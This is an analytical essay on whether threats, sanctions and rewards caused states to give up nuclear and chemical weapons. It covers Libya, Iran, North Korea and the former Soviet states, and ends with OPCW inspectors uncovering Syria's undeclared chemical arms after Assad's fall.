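Iraq and South Africa were both under sanctions when they disarmed. Saddam Hussein had tried to keep his weapons, but F. W. de Klerk no longer wanted his country's, so a government being under pressure when it disarmed doesn't show that pressure was the reason.

The dispute is over whether each government would have disarmed at about the same time without threats or sanctions. Pressure caused the disarmament if the government would otherwise have kept its weapons, but only hastened the decision if it would have given them up some years later anyway.

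Pauly defines coercion as successful only if the target would not have complied without the threat. But Pauly's list of successes includes South Africa's 1989 decision to disarm, which the same book says is sufficiently explained by the white government's wish to keep the bomb from a Black-majority successor. If that motive was enough, South Africa would have disarmed without the threat and does not belong on the list.

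Pressure can also create the willingness to disarm. De Klerk wanted to end South Africa's isolation partly because sanctions had made it so costly. Whether pressure caused the country's disarmament therefore depends on whether we count only the threats aimed at its weapons or every sanction it faced.

### Evidence that can separate the two

The order of events can rule out some causes, because a threat can't explain a decision that came before it. It can also count against a threat that had faded before the decision. Pauly points out that Iran began negotiating only after the danger of an Israeli attack had receded, so fear of bombing is a poor explanation for the timing of the nuclear deal. The order of events is weaker evidence that a threat worked, since a government may act after a threat for some other reason.

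Private records are better evidence of motive. They changed the account of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example. American officials long said that the Soviet Union had given way to the threat of invasion, and they hid their offer to remove American missiles from Turkey. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, historians using Russian archives later found that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been preparing to accept an American promise not to invade Cuba, even if the missiles stayed in Turkey. For the disarmament cases, comparable records exist mainly for South Africa and Iraq. Accounts of Libya, Syria and Iran rely much more on interviews with officials, who often have a policy to defend.

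An offer made before the pressure peaked suggests that the later pressure was unnecessary, at least for what the offer covered. Libya's 1999 offer, the main example, suggests this about the threat of war in 2003. But Libya was still under American sanctions in 1999, so the offer doesn't show how it would have behaved without any pressure.

Finally, some states refused to give in to threats. Pakistan and Israel made no concessions by Pauly's count, and neither did North Korea after its first agreement collapsed. These cases show that pressure is not always enough, but pressure was rarely equal across cases. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help and stopped pressing it hard about the bomb.

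The table applies this evidence to the main cases.

| Case | Most useful evidence | Would it have disarmed at about the same time without pressure? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Sanctions relief depended on ending apartheid; a new president made the decision | Probably, without threats over the bomb; less clear without the apartheid sanctions | Medium |
| Libya, 2003 | Offered up its chemical weapons in 1999 but kept buying nuclear equipment into 2003 | No | Medium |
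| Syria, 2013 | No known earlier offer; agreed within four weeks of the Ghouta attack, facing air strikes | No | High |
| Iran, 2003 | Cut back its weapon design work after the United States invaded Iraq | Probably not | Low |
| Iran, 2013–15 | Expanded enrichment until 2013, then accepted limits in return for sanctions relief | No | Medium |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Moscow refused similar terms in 1981, then accepted after American missiles arrived and Gorbachev took power | Probably not | Low |
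| START I, 1991 | Former Soviet states cut missiles and bombers ahead of schedule | For many of the weapons, yes | Medium |
| Iraq, 1991 | Hid its programs after losing a war, then destroyed them as inspectors closed in | No | High |

The conclusion about Syria is the firmest because so little else changed in those four weeks. Iran's decision in 2003 is much harder to judge. Pauly attributes it to severe and credible military threats, and the timing fits, but historians have little evidence of what Iran's leaders said to one another. The decision was also only partial, because Iran moved its nuclear work underground and into activities it could more easily claim were not for weapons.

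Confidence in the INF verdict is low because the American missiles were deployed and Gorbachev took power within two years of each other. The dates alone can't show whether an older Soviet leader would have accepted the treaty, or whether Gorbachev would have proposed it without the missiles.

### How often threats work

The eight histories are disputed, but in larger sets of cases, most threats between states fail. Besides the 36 percent success rate for stronger states, Pauly cites three counts of American threats, with success rates of 18, 29 and 31 percent.

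Pauly counts 15 successes in 21 threats against nuclear programs, a rate of 71 percent, which looks about twice as good. Pauly also checks how much this rate depends on the choice of cases. Adding Australia and Egypt, where the prospect of sanctions alone probably stopped a program, raises it to 74 percent. Five other cases could count as failures. Governments considered confronting the Soviet Union, France, China and India over their programs but decided against it, and Israel attacked Syria's program in 2007 without first making a demand. The success rate stays above 50 percent even if all five are counted as failures.

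Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, found that sanctions stopped only 3 of the 22 nuclear weapons programs in his data that were already under way, or 14 percent. These figures come from *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of his book *Stopping the Bomb*.

Pauly's and Nicholas Miller's figures differ mostly because the two scholars count different things. Pauly's broad measure includes threats of force and temporary concessions, while Nicholas Miller counts only sanctions and judges them by whether the program ended. Pauly therefore counts South Africa's canceled test of 1977 as a success, while Nicholas Miller counts the sanctions of 1975–82 as a failure. Neither figure measures what the targets would have done without pressure.

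Success rates also count all refusals alike, although some are worse than others. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) considers both the chance that pressure will succeed and the risk that it will provoke a dangerous reaction. Libya's secret nuclear purchases after the 1986 air strikes are an example of such a reaction.

### Programs that never began

The 14 percent figure also leaves out governments that never started a nuclear weapons program because they feared sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that sanctions have worked mainly by deterring these governments. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions against new nuclear programs a believable threat. Leaders whose countries depended on American trade, aid or protection could see what they would lose by seeking a bomb, and did not begin. Most of those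 who went ahead had little to lose, so sanctions rarely stopped them.

Matthew Fuhrmann, a reviewer in the roundtable, compares this to speeding fines. Counting tickets is a bad way to judge a speed limit, because drivers who slow down for fear of a fine never get one.

Suppose 100 governments would all start a nuclear weapons program if nobody threatened them. The United States then threatens sanctions.

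| Type of government | Number | What it does under the threat | How it appears in a count of imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, and believes the threat | 60 | Never starts | Not at all |
| Vulnerable, but doubts the threat | 5 | Starts, then stops when sanctions arrive | Success |
| Able to withstand sanctions | 35 | Starts and continues | Failure |

A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will see 5 successes in 40 cases, a rate of 12.5 percent, even though the threat of sanctions prevented or ended 65 out of 100 programs.

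The same record could also fit a much weaker effect. Suppose that 50 of the 60 governments that never started had no real interest in a bomb. The threat then stopped 15 programs out of a possible 50, or 30 percent, but the researcher still sees 5 successes in 40 cases. The size of the unseen effect depends on what the governments that never started would have done without the threat, which the researcher can't learn by counting sanctions.

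Nicholas Miller therefore looks for a pattern that only the threat of sanctions would produce. If that threat deters countries from starting nuclear weapons programs, dependence on the United States should have a stronger effect after the laws of the late 1970s than before. He finds this pattern in a statistical analysis of countries around the world from 1950 to 2000. No country firmly aligned with the United States has started a nuclear weapons program since the late 1970s, though several less dependent countries have.

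Other changes happened at almost the same time. The NPT took effect in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology began coordinating their controls in the mid-1970s. Fuhrmann suspects that the treaty caused some of the effect credited to American laws. Nicholas Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programs between 1970 and 1976, after the treaty took effect but before the laws passed. That is reasonable, but many of the countries that most worried Washington had not yet ratified the treaty, so its full effect may have come later. Miller has a better reply on export controls, which should have held back America's friends and other countries alike.

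American protection might also explain the pattern, because a country with American troops on its soil has less need for a bomb. But it was not always enough, since South Korea had that protection when it started its program.

The argument's main weakness is its lack of evidence from inside the governments concerned. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, notes that *Stopping the Bomb* mostly infers what leaders believed from what they did. Taiwan, for example, may have continued its program because it doubted the American threat, thought it could hide the work, or feared that Washington would abandon it anyway. Nicholas Miller agrees that more records from these governments would have improved the book. The threat of sanctions probably prevented some programs, but nobody can say with much confidence how many.

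A government's reaction to a punishment it did not expect is a cleaner test of whether pressure works, because the government could not have allowed for that punishment when it started its program. South Korea and Taiwan began their programs before the American threat was believable and gave in once it was. Fuhrmann adds that Iran and Iraq may have backed down because they had expected only American sanctions but faced broad international ones.

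*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) applies similar reasoning to nuclear threats. When states can see a crisis coming, the weaker or less committed ones tend to stay out. Those that remain are closely matched, so their relative strength no longer predicts who will win. When a threat takes the target by surprise, this sorting has not happened, so nuclear strength should affect the outcome. The study covers every attempt at nuclear compellence since 1945.

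If the governments that start programs are the hardest to influence, the record of Libya, Iran and Iraq is likely to understate how effective threats can be. It is still a fairly good guide to what enforcers should expect once a determined government has a program under way.

### Willingness and pressure together

Disarmament may require both pressure and willingness. Suppose a government values its weapons at 60 and loses 40 to sanctions, so it keeps the weapons. Under the same sanctions, a new leader who values them at only 30 gives them up. Without sanctions, that leader would have kept them too, although observers will naturally credit the change of leader. On this view, willingness determines whether disarmament is possible, and pressure affects when a government acts and what terms it accepts.

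South Africa differs because De Klerk's government had come to see the bombs as a liability. A government that sees its weapons that way will disarm without any pressure, so South Africa is a poor model for dealing with governments that want to keep theirs.

*Delaying Doomsday* (Mehta 2020) finds statistical evidence that outside incentives and changes of leadership both affect whether states give up nuclear weapons programs. Mehta examined all states that had engaged in nuclear weapons activity and compared when they received rewards or punishments with when they gave up their programs. States were more likely to do so when offers combined rewards and punishments, backed by the possibility of military force. Mehta reads the Iran deal this way, with Hassan Rouhani's election as president in 2013 giving outside offers a chance to work. This evidence also has a selection problem, because governments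 may make their best offers to states that already look ready to accept.

It is also hard to say when a state has given up. Ariel Levite argues that many states have been hedging, or staying able to build a bomb without committing to build one. Pressure on a hedging state may change how close it stays to a weapon more than whether it wants one. The result can also be temporary. Mehta describes how the United States persuaded India to suspend its pursuit of the bomb, but India had become a full nuclear power by 1998. *(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (Mattiacci and Jones 2016) allows for such reversals by modeling a state's costs and benefits separately in each phase of a program.

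The combined view is sensible, but it can fit almost any outcome if we judge a government's willingness only by whether it disarmed. A change of leader is a more useful sign because we can see it beforehand. The view is supported by South Africa, the Soviet Union and Iran in 2013, where new leaders took office before the decisions. But Qaddafi, Assad and Saddam had each ruled for more than a decade when they gave in, so pressure can also make leaders give up weapons they would rather keep.

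Those reluctant leaders disarmed less completely, at least at first. De Klerk destroyed every bomb, while Assad, Saddam and Qaddafi each left some weapons out of their declarations. With so few cases this could be a coincidence, and these three also had more to fear from the governments pressing them. But a leader who disarms only to avoid punishment has little reason to give up weapons that nobody else knows about.

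## Whether sanctions relief and rewards produce compliance

Governments that disarm under pressure expect something in return. Libya and Iran mainly wanted an end to sanctions. North Korea also negotiated for fuel and power reactors it had never had.

Governments value sanctions relief and rewards differently. A government under sanctions often sees relief as the return of its own property, so it feels little gratitude and resents delay. It may also fear that the sanctions will return, whereas nobody can take back a reward such as fuel oil once it has been used.

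Suppose a government values its weapons program at 30 and relief from sanctions at 40, but thinks there is only an even chance the relief will arrive. The offer is worth 20 to it. An additional reward worth more than 10, delivered in advance, would be enough to make the deal worth accepting. If the government doubts the reward as much as the relief, the reward has to be worth more than 20.

### How the sanctions on Iran ended

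Iran faced several sets of sanctions, and each had its own legal basis.

| Sanctions | How they ended in January 2016 | How they could return |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | Six earlier resolutions lapsed | Snapback |
| European Union | Member governments lifted most of them | A new unanimous decision by the members |
| US presidential orders | President Obama revoked several | A new order |
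| US laws against foreign companies dealing with Iran | Obama waived them for limited periods | A president could let the waivers expire |
| US embargo on Americans dealing with Iran | Mostly stayed in force | Not applicable |

Only Congress could repeal the American sanctions laws, so the president had to renew the main waivers every 120 or 180 days. A company considering a ten-year investment in Iran therefore had to guess what the next president would do.

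### Why banks stayed away

Richard Nephew, who was the chief sanctions expert on the American negotiating team, found in *Six Months Later* (2016) that the United States, the EU and the UN had taken every legal step the deal required, but that Iran was getting the benefits slowly.

Banks' reluctance to do business with Iran was the main obstacle. The United States could still cut a foreign bank off from its financial system for dealing with Iranians under sanctions. These included the Revolutionary Guards, a military force with interests throughout the economy, so a bank could not always tell who was behind a transaction. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas had agreed to pay almost $9 billion for breaking American sanctions, and few banks could expect to earn enough in Iran to justify that risk. They also worried that state regulators, such as New York's, might be stricter than the federal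 government.

Iran complained of "Iranophobia" among bankers, according to the International Business Times' *Iran Says European Banks Reluctant To Resume Transactions With It*. But Iran caused some of the trouble itself. Its banks held many bad loans, and the international body that sets rules against money laundering still warned about Iran's financing of terrorism. Iran had also spent three years arguing over a new contract for foreign oil companies.

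Oil production recovered faster, rising from 2.9 million barrels a day in January 2016 to 3.8 million in late May, according to the Wilson Center's *A Year On, Iran's Nuclear Deal is Helping its Economy*. But the Washington Institute calculated that Iran was earning less from exports than before, because the price had halved. The table also shows what Iran would have earned at the lower price without relief.

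| Situation | Exports (million barrels a day) | Price per barrel | Income per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions, before the price fell | 1.3 | $100 | $130 million |
| Sanctions, after the price fell | 1.3 | $50 | $65 million |
| Relief, after the price fell | 2.3 | $50 | $115 million |

On these figures, sanctions relief was worth about $50 million a day, but Iranians comparing their income with that of a few years earlier would have seen a loss.

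Iran also regained access to money frozen abroad. The US Treasury estimated in 2015 that Iran would be able to use about $50 billion, roughly half the total, because the rest was already committed. The National Interest's *America Still Has Iran Sanctions* reported that Iran's government had hoped for economic growth of 8 percent. The International Monetary Fund later put growth at 7.4 percent, most of it from oil, but the Associated Press' *IMF says Iran rebounds after nuclear deal, but danger looms* reported that ordinary Iranians had seen little benefit.

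Even so, partial relief was apparently enough to keep Iran in the deal for two years.

### Libya's relief and its complaints

Libya gave up its most dangerous equipment first and then received relief in stages. The dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Libya's Disarmament and Relations with the United States*.

| Date | What Libya had recently done | What it received |
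|---|---|---|
| February 26, 2004 | Let the United States fly out nuclear equipment | End of the US travel ban; American companies could negotiate to recover their old Libyan holdings |
| April 23, 2004 | Destroyed its empty chemical bombs; gave up its Scud-C missiles and more centrifuge parts | Most trade with the United States |
| June 28, 2004 | Gave the IAEA the fuller declaration that the Additional Protocol requires | Direct diplomatic ties with the United States |
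| September 20, 2004 | Completed most of its disarmament, by the American account | Release of frozen assets; direct flights; end of most remaining sanctions |
| October 11, 2004 | No new weapons step | End of the EU arms embargo, partly so that Libya could police migration |
| May 15, 2006 | Promised not to support terrorism | Full diplomatic relations; steps to remove it from the US terrorism list |

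The last American sanctions, including a ban on arms sales, were tied to terrorism rather than weapons programs, so they lasted almost two years after the weapons work was mostly finished.

Qaddafi was dissatisfied well before then. "They promised, but we haven't seen anything yet," he said in an interview reported in Dawn's *Qadhafi not happy with US, UK on WMDs* (2005), four months after the United States lifted most of its sanctions. He wanted something like the Marshall Plan, the American program that helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War. He later complained that the West had not helped turn his weapons program into nuclear power, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Gadaffi* (2007).

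This was a weak complaint about sanctions relief. Libya had a better case about rewards, though the promises were vague. Arms Control Today's *Details Bedevil Libyan Grand Bargain* reports that the United States and Britain had publicly promised only better relations. In 2005, however, an American agency announced cooperation on research reactors and nuclear medicine, which two years later amounted to training, seminars and eight expert visits. St. John describes how Congress also held up the new ambassador's confirmation and the money for an embassy.

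Libya was slow to finish disarming. In June 2007 it canceled a contract with the United States to destroy its mustard agent and other chemicals, partly over who would pay. It also had not sold the approximately 1,000 tonnes of uranium ore concentrate it had promised to sell, and annual checks on its remaining Scud missiles had not taken place. In 2009 it delayed a shipment of highly enriched uranium to Russia for a month. By then the United States had few sanctions left to lift, but little remained in Libya that could help anyone build a bomb.

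### What North Korea was promised

North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. The crisis ended on October 21, 1994, with the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. In return, the United States would arrange for two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making plutonium for bombs, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would get 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first light-water reactor was ready. The two governments would also move toward normal relations, and the United States would formally assure North Korea that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the country.

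Clinton (1994), in *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances*, promised to use the "full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and fuel. But Congress controlled the money, and less than three weeks later the Republicans, many of whom opposed the deal, won control of Congress.

An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), delivered the fuel and managed the reactor project. It relied on voluntary contributions and was often short of money. The fuel due by October 1997 arrived about two months late, which the Arms Control Association's *'Canning,' Fuel Deliveries On Track in North Korea* attributes partly to poor North Korean facilities for unloading and storing it. KEDO completed the deliveries due in October 2000 and October 2001 about four months late.

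The total shortfall was small. By the end of 2001, KEDO had delivered 3.10 million of the 3.15 million tonnes due, according to figures in its annual report (KEDO 2002). North Korea's tanks held 296,000 tonnes, more than seven months' supply at that year's rate of use. At least by then, the delays had probably damaged trust more than the electricity supply.

The reactors were much further behind. Workers began digging the foundations in September 2001 and poured the first concrete in August 2002, so neither reactor could have run before 2008. North Korea had also agreed to repay the cost of the reactors, interest-free, over twenty years.

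North Korea caused some of the delay. Its 1998 missile test damaged relations, and in April 2000 it withdrew about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over their contract. KEDO brought in about 430 workers from Uzbekistan to replace them.

The two sides also disagreed about inspections. Under the agreement, North Korea had to satisfy the IAEA about its past plutonium production once a "significant portion" of the project was complete, but before key nuclear parts arrived. The IAEA needed three to four years for this, so Washington wanted inspections to start early, but North Korea refused. Nuclear Engineering International's *Another KEDO delay* reported that South Korean manufacturers would have the heavy components ready by the end of 2003 but might have to keep them until the inspectors finished.

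### Who broke the Agreed Framework

In 2002, American intelligence concluded that North Korea was secretly seeking the technology to enrich uranium. American officials raised this at a meeting in October and said afterward that the North Koreans had admitted it, which North Korea denied. On November 14, KEDO announced that it would stop oil shipments starting in December. Four weeks later, North Korea said it would restart its frozen reactor. It expelled the inspectors at the end of the year and announced its withdrawal from the NPT on January 10, 2003. KEDO suspended work on the new reactors that December and abandoned them in 2006.

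According to the US government, North Korea accepted the oil while secretly seeking another way to make a bomb. The freeze covered only plutonium, but the agreement also required North Korea to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment plants.

North Korea replied that the United States had never kept its side of the deal. The reactors were years late, and Washington had not eased its main trade sanctions until June 2000. In January 2002, President Bush called North Korea part of an "axis of evil", and a leaked review of nuclear policy that month listed it as a possible target. Some American officials wanted the deal to end. John Bolton later described the enrichment intelligence as "the hammer I had been looking for", according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

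North Korea's breach was the more serious, since the agreement existed to keep it from making bombs. A. Q. Khan confessed in 2004 to helping its nuclear program for many years, so the 2002 speech probably doesn't explain why it began enrichment. It may have wanted insurance against American delays, or it may never have intended to give up the bomb. But stopping the oil removed its main reason to keep the plutonium freeze, which it was still observing. The former American ambassador Thomas Hubbard estimated that without the agreement North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. Even if that figure is much too high, the rewards had kept Yongbyon from producing new plutonium for eight years.

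### Rewards for giving up Soviet warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine and about 1,400 in Kazakhstan. Belarus had 81 mobile missiles with one warhead each. By November 1996, all three countries had sent every warhead to Russia.

Ukraine bargained hardest, arguing that it deserved payment for the valuable uranium in the warheads. In January 1994, the presidents of Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that, over ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads and Russia would send Ukraine reactor fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States would advance Russia $60 million toward the fuel and give Ukraine at least $175 million to help dismantle missiles and silos. The United States also paid for dismantling work in Kazakhstan and Belarus, and in 1994 it bought about 600 kilograms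 of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan.

The three countries also received written security assurances, known as the Budapest Memorandums, in December 1994. The United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect their borders and not to use force or economic pressure against them. Ukraine had wanted a binding guarantee, but nobody promised to defend it, and Russia later invaded.

These cases are weaker evidence for rewards than they look, because Russia controlled the launch codes and the three new governments could not easily have maintained the weapons. They also needed Western money and recognition. For Ukraine, the rewards probably mattered most to when it gave up the weapons and on what terms.

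### Blackmail and timing

Paying one government to stop a weapons program probably does not strongly encourage others to start one, though this is a common objection to rewards. If it did, we would expect poor countries to start programs in order to be paid to stop, and few have. The payments are also modest. North Korea's fuel oil cost KEDO about $91 million in 2001, less than Libya paid Khan for its enrichment plant.

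The danger is greater with a government that has already been rewarded but still has something to bargain with. North Korea kept its reactor and about 8,000 spent fuel rods, so it could threaten to restart the program whenever it wanted better terms. Libya could complain, but it could not easily restart its program because its centrifuges had been moved to Tennessee. Rewarding removal is therefore safer than rewarding a freeze, though a government that distrusts the other side will be less willing to agree to removal.

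Other critics worry that early relief gives away leverage, while supporters of quick relief argue that delay destroys trust. Libya's slow progress after 2006 supports the critics, but it involved only the less dangerous items that remained. In North Korea, the largest reward was due at the end, and years of delay gave both sides reasons to doubt that it would come. The Ukrainian exchange avoided both problems by matching fuel deliveries to warhead shipments over the same ten months. A security assurance cannot be scheduled this way, because a country depends on it most after giving up its last warhead.

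## How much the inspectors missed

A government can win sanctions relief, or avoid an attack, by giving up the weapons it declares. It therefore has a reason to leave some out, as Libya and Syria both did. Outsiders learned of most of these omissions only after rebels had overthrown the rulers responsible.

Resolution 2118 required Syria to give up its entire chemical weapons program, and by that standard the operation of 2013–14 failed. How badly it failed depends on what Assad kept and what he could do with it. If the aim was only to shrink the arsenal, removing the declared weapons was a success even though he kept others.

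### The dispute over Syria's declaration

In 2014 the OPCW formed a team to check whether Syria's declaration was accurate and complete. The organization has since listed 26 issues and settled seven. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), the other 19 involve potentially large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. One long-running question concerned roughly 2,000 chemical bombs that Syria said it had converted into conventional weapons and then used or destroyed. Inspectors can't count bombs that have exploded, and they had the same problem with the shells Iraq blew up in secret.

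Syrian forces meanwhile continued to use chemical weapons. In some attacks they used chlorine, which the treaty allows countries to keep for purposes such as treating water but not to use as a weapon. In January 2026 the OPCW reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. Chlorine attacks revealed little about hidden stocks, because chlorine is easy to obtain.

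Sarin has no ordinary use. OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017, shortly before a deadlier one in Idlib province. al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) concludes that Syria had either kept some sarin back or started making it again.

In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, and to resolve the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the member states took away its voting rights. L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* describes this step as unprecedented. The penalty was mild for a government that had survived ten years of war and sanctions, and Assad never completed the declaration.

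### Why inspectors could not settle it

Chemical samples gave inspectors some of their best evidence. In September 2020, they took samples from large storage containers at a site Syria had declared, and laboratories found a pure chemical warfare agent. Inspectors can use such a result to prove that an agent was present, but not to determine how much Syria had made or where the rest had gone. In South Africa, inspectors had been able to compare the uranium entering a plant with the uranium leaving it. To do the same with Syria's chemicals, they would have needed reliable records of what the government had bought, produced and used.

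They did not have those records. Assad's government had given the OPCW insufficient and inaccurate information, according to UN News' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction*. Syria amended its declaration more than a dozen times as inspectors raised new questions. As in Iraq, each correction filled a gap but also showed that the previous declaration was wrong.

Inspectors also depended on the government they were investigating. Resolution 2118 entitled them to immediate access to any site, but they still needed visas, escorts and a safe route through a war zone. In 2021 Syria refused a visa to the team's leading technical expert, and the consultations stalled. Only the Security Council could have imposed sanctions for this, and Russia could veto them.

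The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets any member state demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. No state requested a challenge inspection in Syria.

There were some good reasons for caution. The requesting government must name the site, so it needs precise, recent intelligence. The host then has up to 36 hours after the inspectors land to bring them there, which might be enough time to move a few truckloads of bombs. If the inspectors had found nothing, Syria and Russia would have presented the result as proof of innocence. But refusing to admit them would have been a clear violation, and even a failed inspection might have disrupted efforts to hide weapons. Because nobody tried, we don't know whether the procedure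 would have worked against a government determined to cheat.

### What turned up after Assad fell

Assad fled in December 2024. Two months later the head of the OPCW met the new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Damascus, and in March 2025 inspectors began visiting sites. Assad's government had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the program.

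The inspectors could now question the people who had worked on the weapons. Those interviews supported the view that Assad's government had not declared the whole program, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). Inspectors had spent a decade asking Assad's officials for documents. By June 2026 the new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages, UN News reported.

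The largest discovery came in May 2026, at several undeclared sites in central and northern Syria. The OPCW reported dozens of munitions. Syria's ambassador to the organization, Mohamad Katoub, put the number at more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. The searches also turned up ingredients for sarin, equipment for mixing and storing chemicals, and hexamine, which Assad's forces had used to stabilize sarin. Some of the bombs matched the types dropped on Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

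In June, Syria added another production facility to its declaration, along with a chemical used to make nerve agents, two storage sites and some empty munitions. The OPCW had already verified the destruction of 27 declared production facilities. In July its Executive Council restored Syria's rights. In early September the OPCW announced that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026) records the Security Council meeting that provided these details.

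At the same meeting, the American representative described the bombs and rockets then awaiting destruction as empty. Empty bombs are still chemical weapons under the treaty, and Assad's forces could have filled them. But the empty bombs do not show that he kept a large stock ready to use. The more worrying evidence about chemicals comes from decaying barrels that inspectors found buried. Samples from August 2025 contained one chemical warfare agent, and samples from January 2026 contained another. The OPCW has not published the quantity.

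Many of the 100 suspected sites may turn out to have held no weapons. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, including a few from Assad's original list, and thought at least four might have to be declared.

Even with a cooperative government, inspectors have lost evidence. In August 2025, former weapons experts told them about 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo that might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors didn't reach the site until January 2026, partly because the area was dangerous. By then the cylinders were gone, and somebody had emptied more than a dozen large containers there. The Syrian authorities said that the cylinders had left the site on December 24 and had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. Inspectors went there and saw pieces that may have come from gas cylinders, but nobody can now test what the cylinders contained. The authorities opened an investigation,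 and the OPCW has not accused the new government of hiding anything.

After Assad fell, Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites to keep the weapons from what its foreign minister called radicals. Katoub said the strikes had complicated the search, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026). He did not expect Syria ever to be able to produce a completely accurate declaration. In late November, the OPCW still counted 19 of the 26 issues as open, Euronews' Arabic service (2026) reported.

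Russia disputes who owned the newly found weapons. It told the Security Council that armed groups had controlled much of Syria during the war and that the Islamic State had used chemical weapons. Both statements are true, but neither explains the aerial bombs well, because Assad's opponents had no real air force to drop them.

### Libya's hidden shells

Libya gave inspectors much less cause for suspicion. In 2004 it declared bulk mustard agent and thousands of empty bombs, and let American and British experts visit even undeclared sites. American intelligence had expected about 100 tonnes of chemical agent, roughly four times what Libya declared. The analysts seem to have overestimated, because no stock of that size has ever turned up.

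But Libya had not declared all its chemical weapons. In November 2011, about a month after rebels killed Qaddafi, the new authorities told the OPCW about another stock, which included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Inspectors examined them in January 2012. Libya destroyed the last of its filled munitions in January 2014, with American, German and Canadian help. About 500 tonnes of less dangerous chemicals remained in Libya until 2016, when an international operation shipped them to Germany to keep them away from the Islamic State. A plant there finished destroying them around the start of 2018.

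Libya had declared more than 90 percent of its mustard agent, and what it hid weighed only a tonne or two. But the hidden stock included filled shells, the part of the arsenal closest to being usable in battle. Qaddafi is not known to have used them, even while he was losing the civil war. The experts who worked in Libya in 2004 missed these shells even though they had better access than inspectors ever had in Syria under Assad.

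### Most of an arsenal, or enough to kill

Kimball describes the 1,308 tonnes of chemicals removed from Syria as the vast majority of the arsenal. That is plausible, but nobody has published a reliable total for what Syria had in 2013, so we can't calculate the share.

The percentage would also be a poor measure of the danger. UN investigators estimated that one type of rocket fired at Ghouta held about 56 liters. A tonne of sarin is a little over 900 liters, enough to fill 16 such rockets. If Syria had owned 1,309 tonnes of chemicals and kept one tonne of finished sarin, it would have surrendered more than 99.9 percent of its arsenal and could still have carried out a serious attack.

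The best argument for the operation is what might have happened to the chemicals without it. Six days after the last shipment left in June 2014, the Islamic State declared a caliphate, and it soon controlled much of eastern Syria. When Assad's army collapsed ten years later, its bases were open to looters and rival armed groups. At either time, more than a thousand tonnes of chemicals would have been a much bigger problem than the remnants were.

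Assad's later sarin attacks also killed far fewer people than the one on Ghouta. Losing most of his stock may have contributed, but so may his fear of American retaliation and his ability to use chlorine instead.

Critics give more weight to the deception. Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. The finds support that description, since a government is unlikely to forget a production facility, dozens of bombs and the ingredients for sarin. On this view, the agreement protected Assad from air strikes and let him present himself as a compliant member of the treaty while he kept the means to break it.

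Western leaders made this easier by overstating the result. In July 2014, John Kerry said that the deal had got all of Syria's chemical weapons out. The OPCW was more careful. It certified the destruction of what Syria had declared, but in monthly reports that governments could read, it said it could not confirm the declaration itself.

On balance, the operation was worth doing, because it removed a large quantity of dangerous chemicals that no other available policy would have removed. But it should not count as a successful disarmament, because the agreement was supposed to leave Assad unable to attack people with nerve agents, and he used them again less than three years after the last shipment.

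### What changes of government revealed

In both Libya and Syria, fuller disclosure came from a new government. New leaders have less to fear from confessing, because they can blame their predecessors for the weapons and the lies about them. They also want foreign recognition and help. South Africa is a partial exception. De Klerk disclosed bombs that his own party had built, but he too was a new president, and he kept them secret for more than three years.

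Iraq shows that a change of government can also reveal how little was hidden.

| Country | What inspectors thought before the government fell | What searches found afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | Could not confirm that all the old weapons were gone | No active programs, only old munitions from before 1991 |
| Libya, 2011 | Largely satisfied with the declaration | Several hundred filled shells |
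| Syria, 2024 | Had doubted the declaration since 2014 | More than 70 bombs and rockets so far, sarin ingredients and another production facility |

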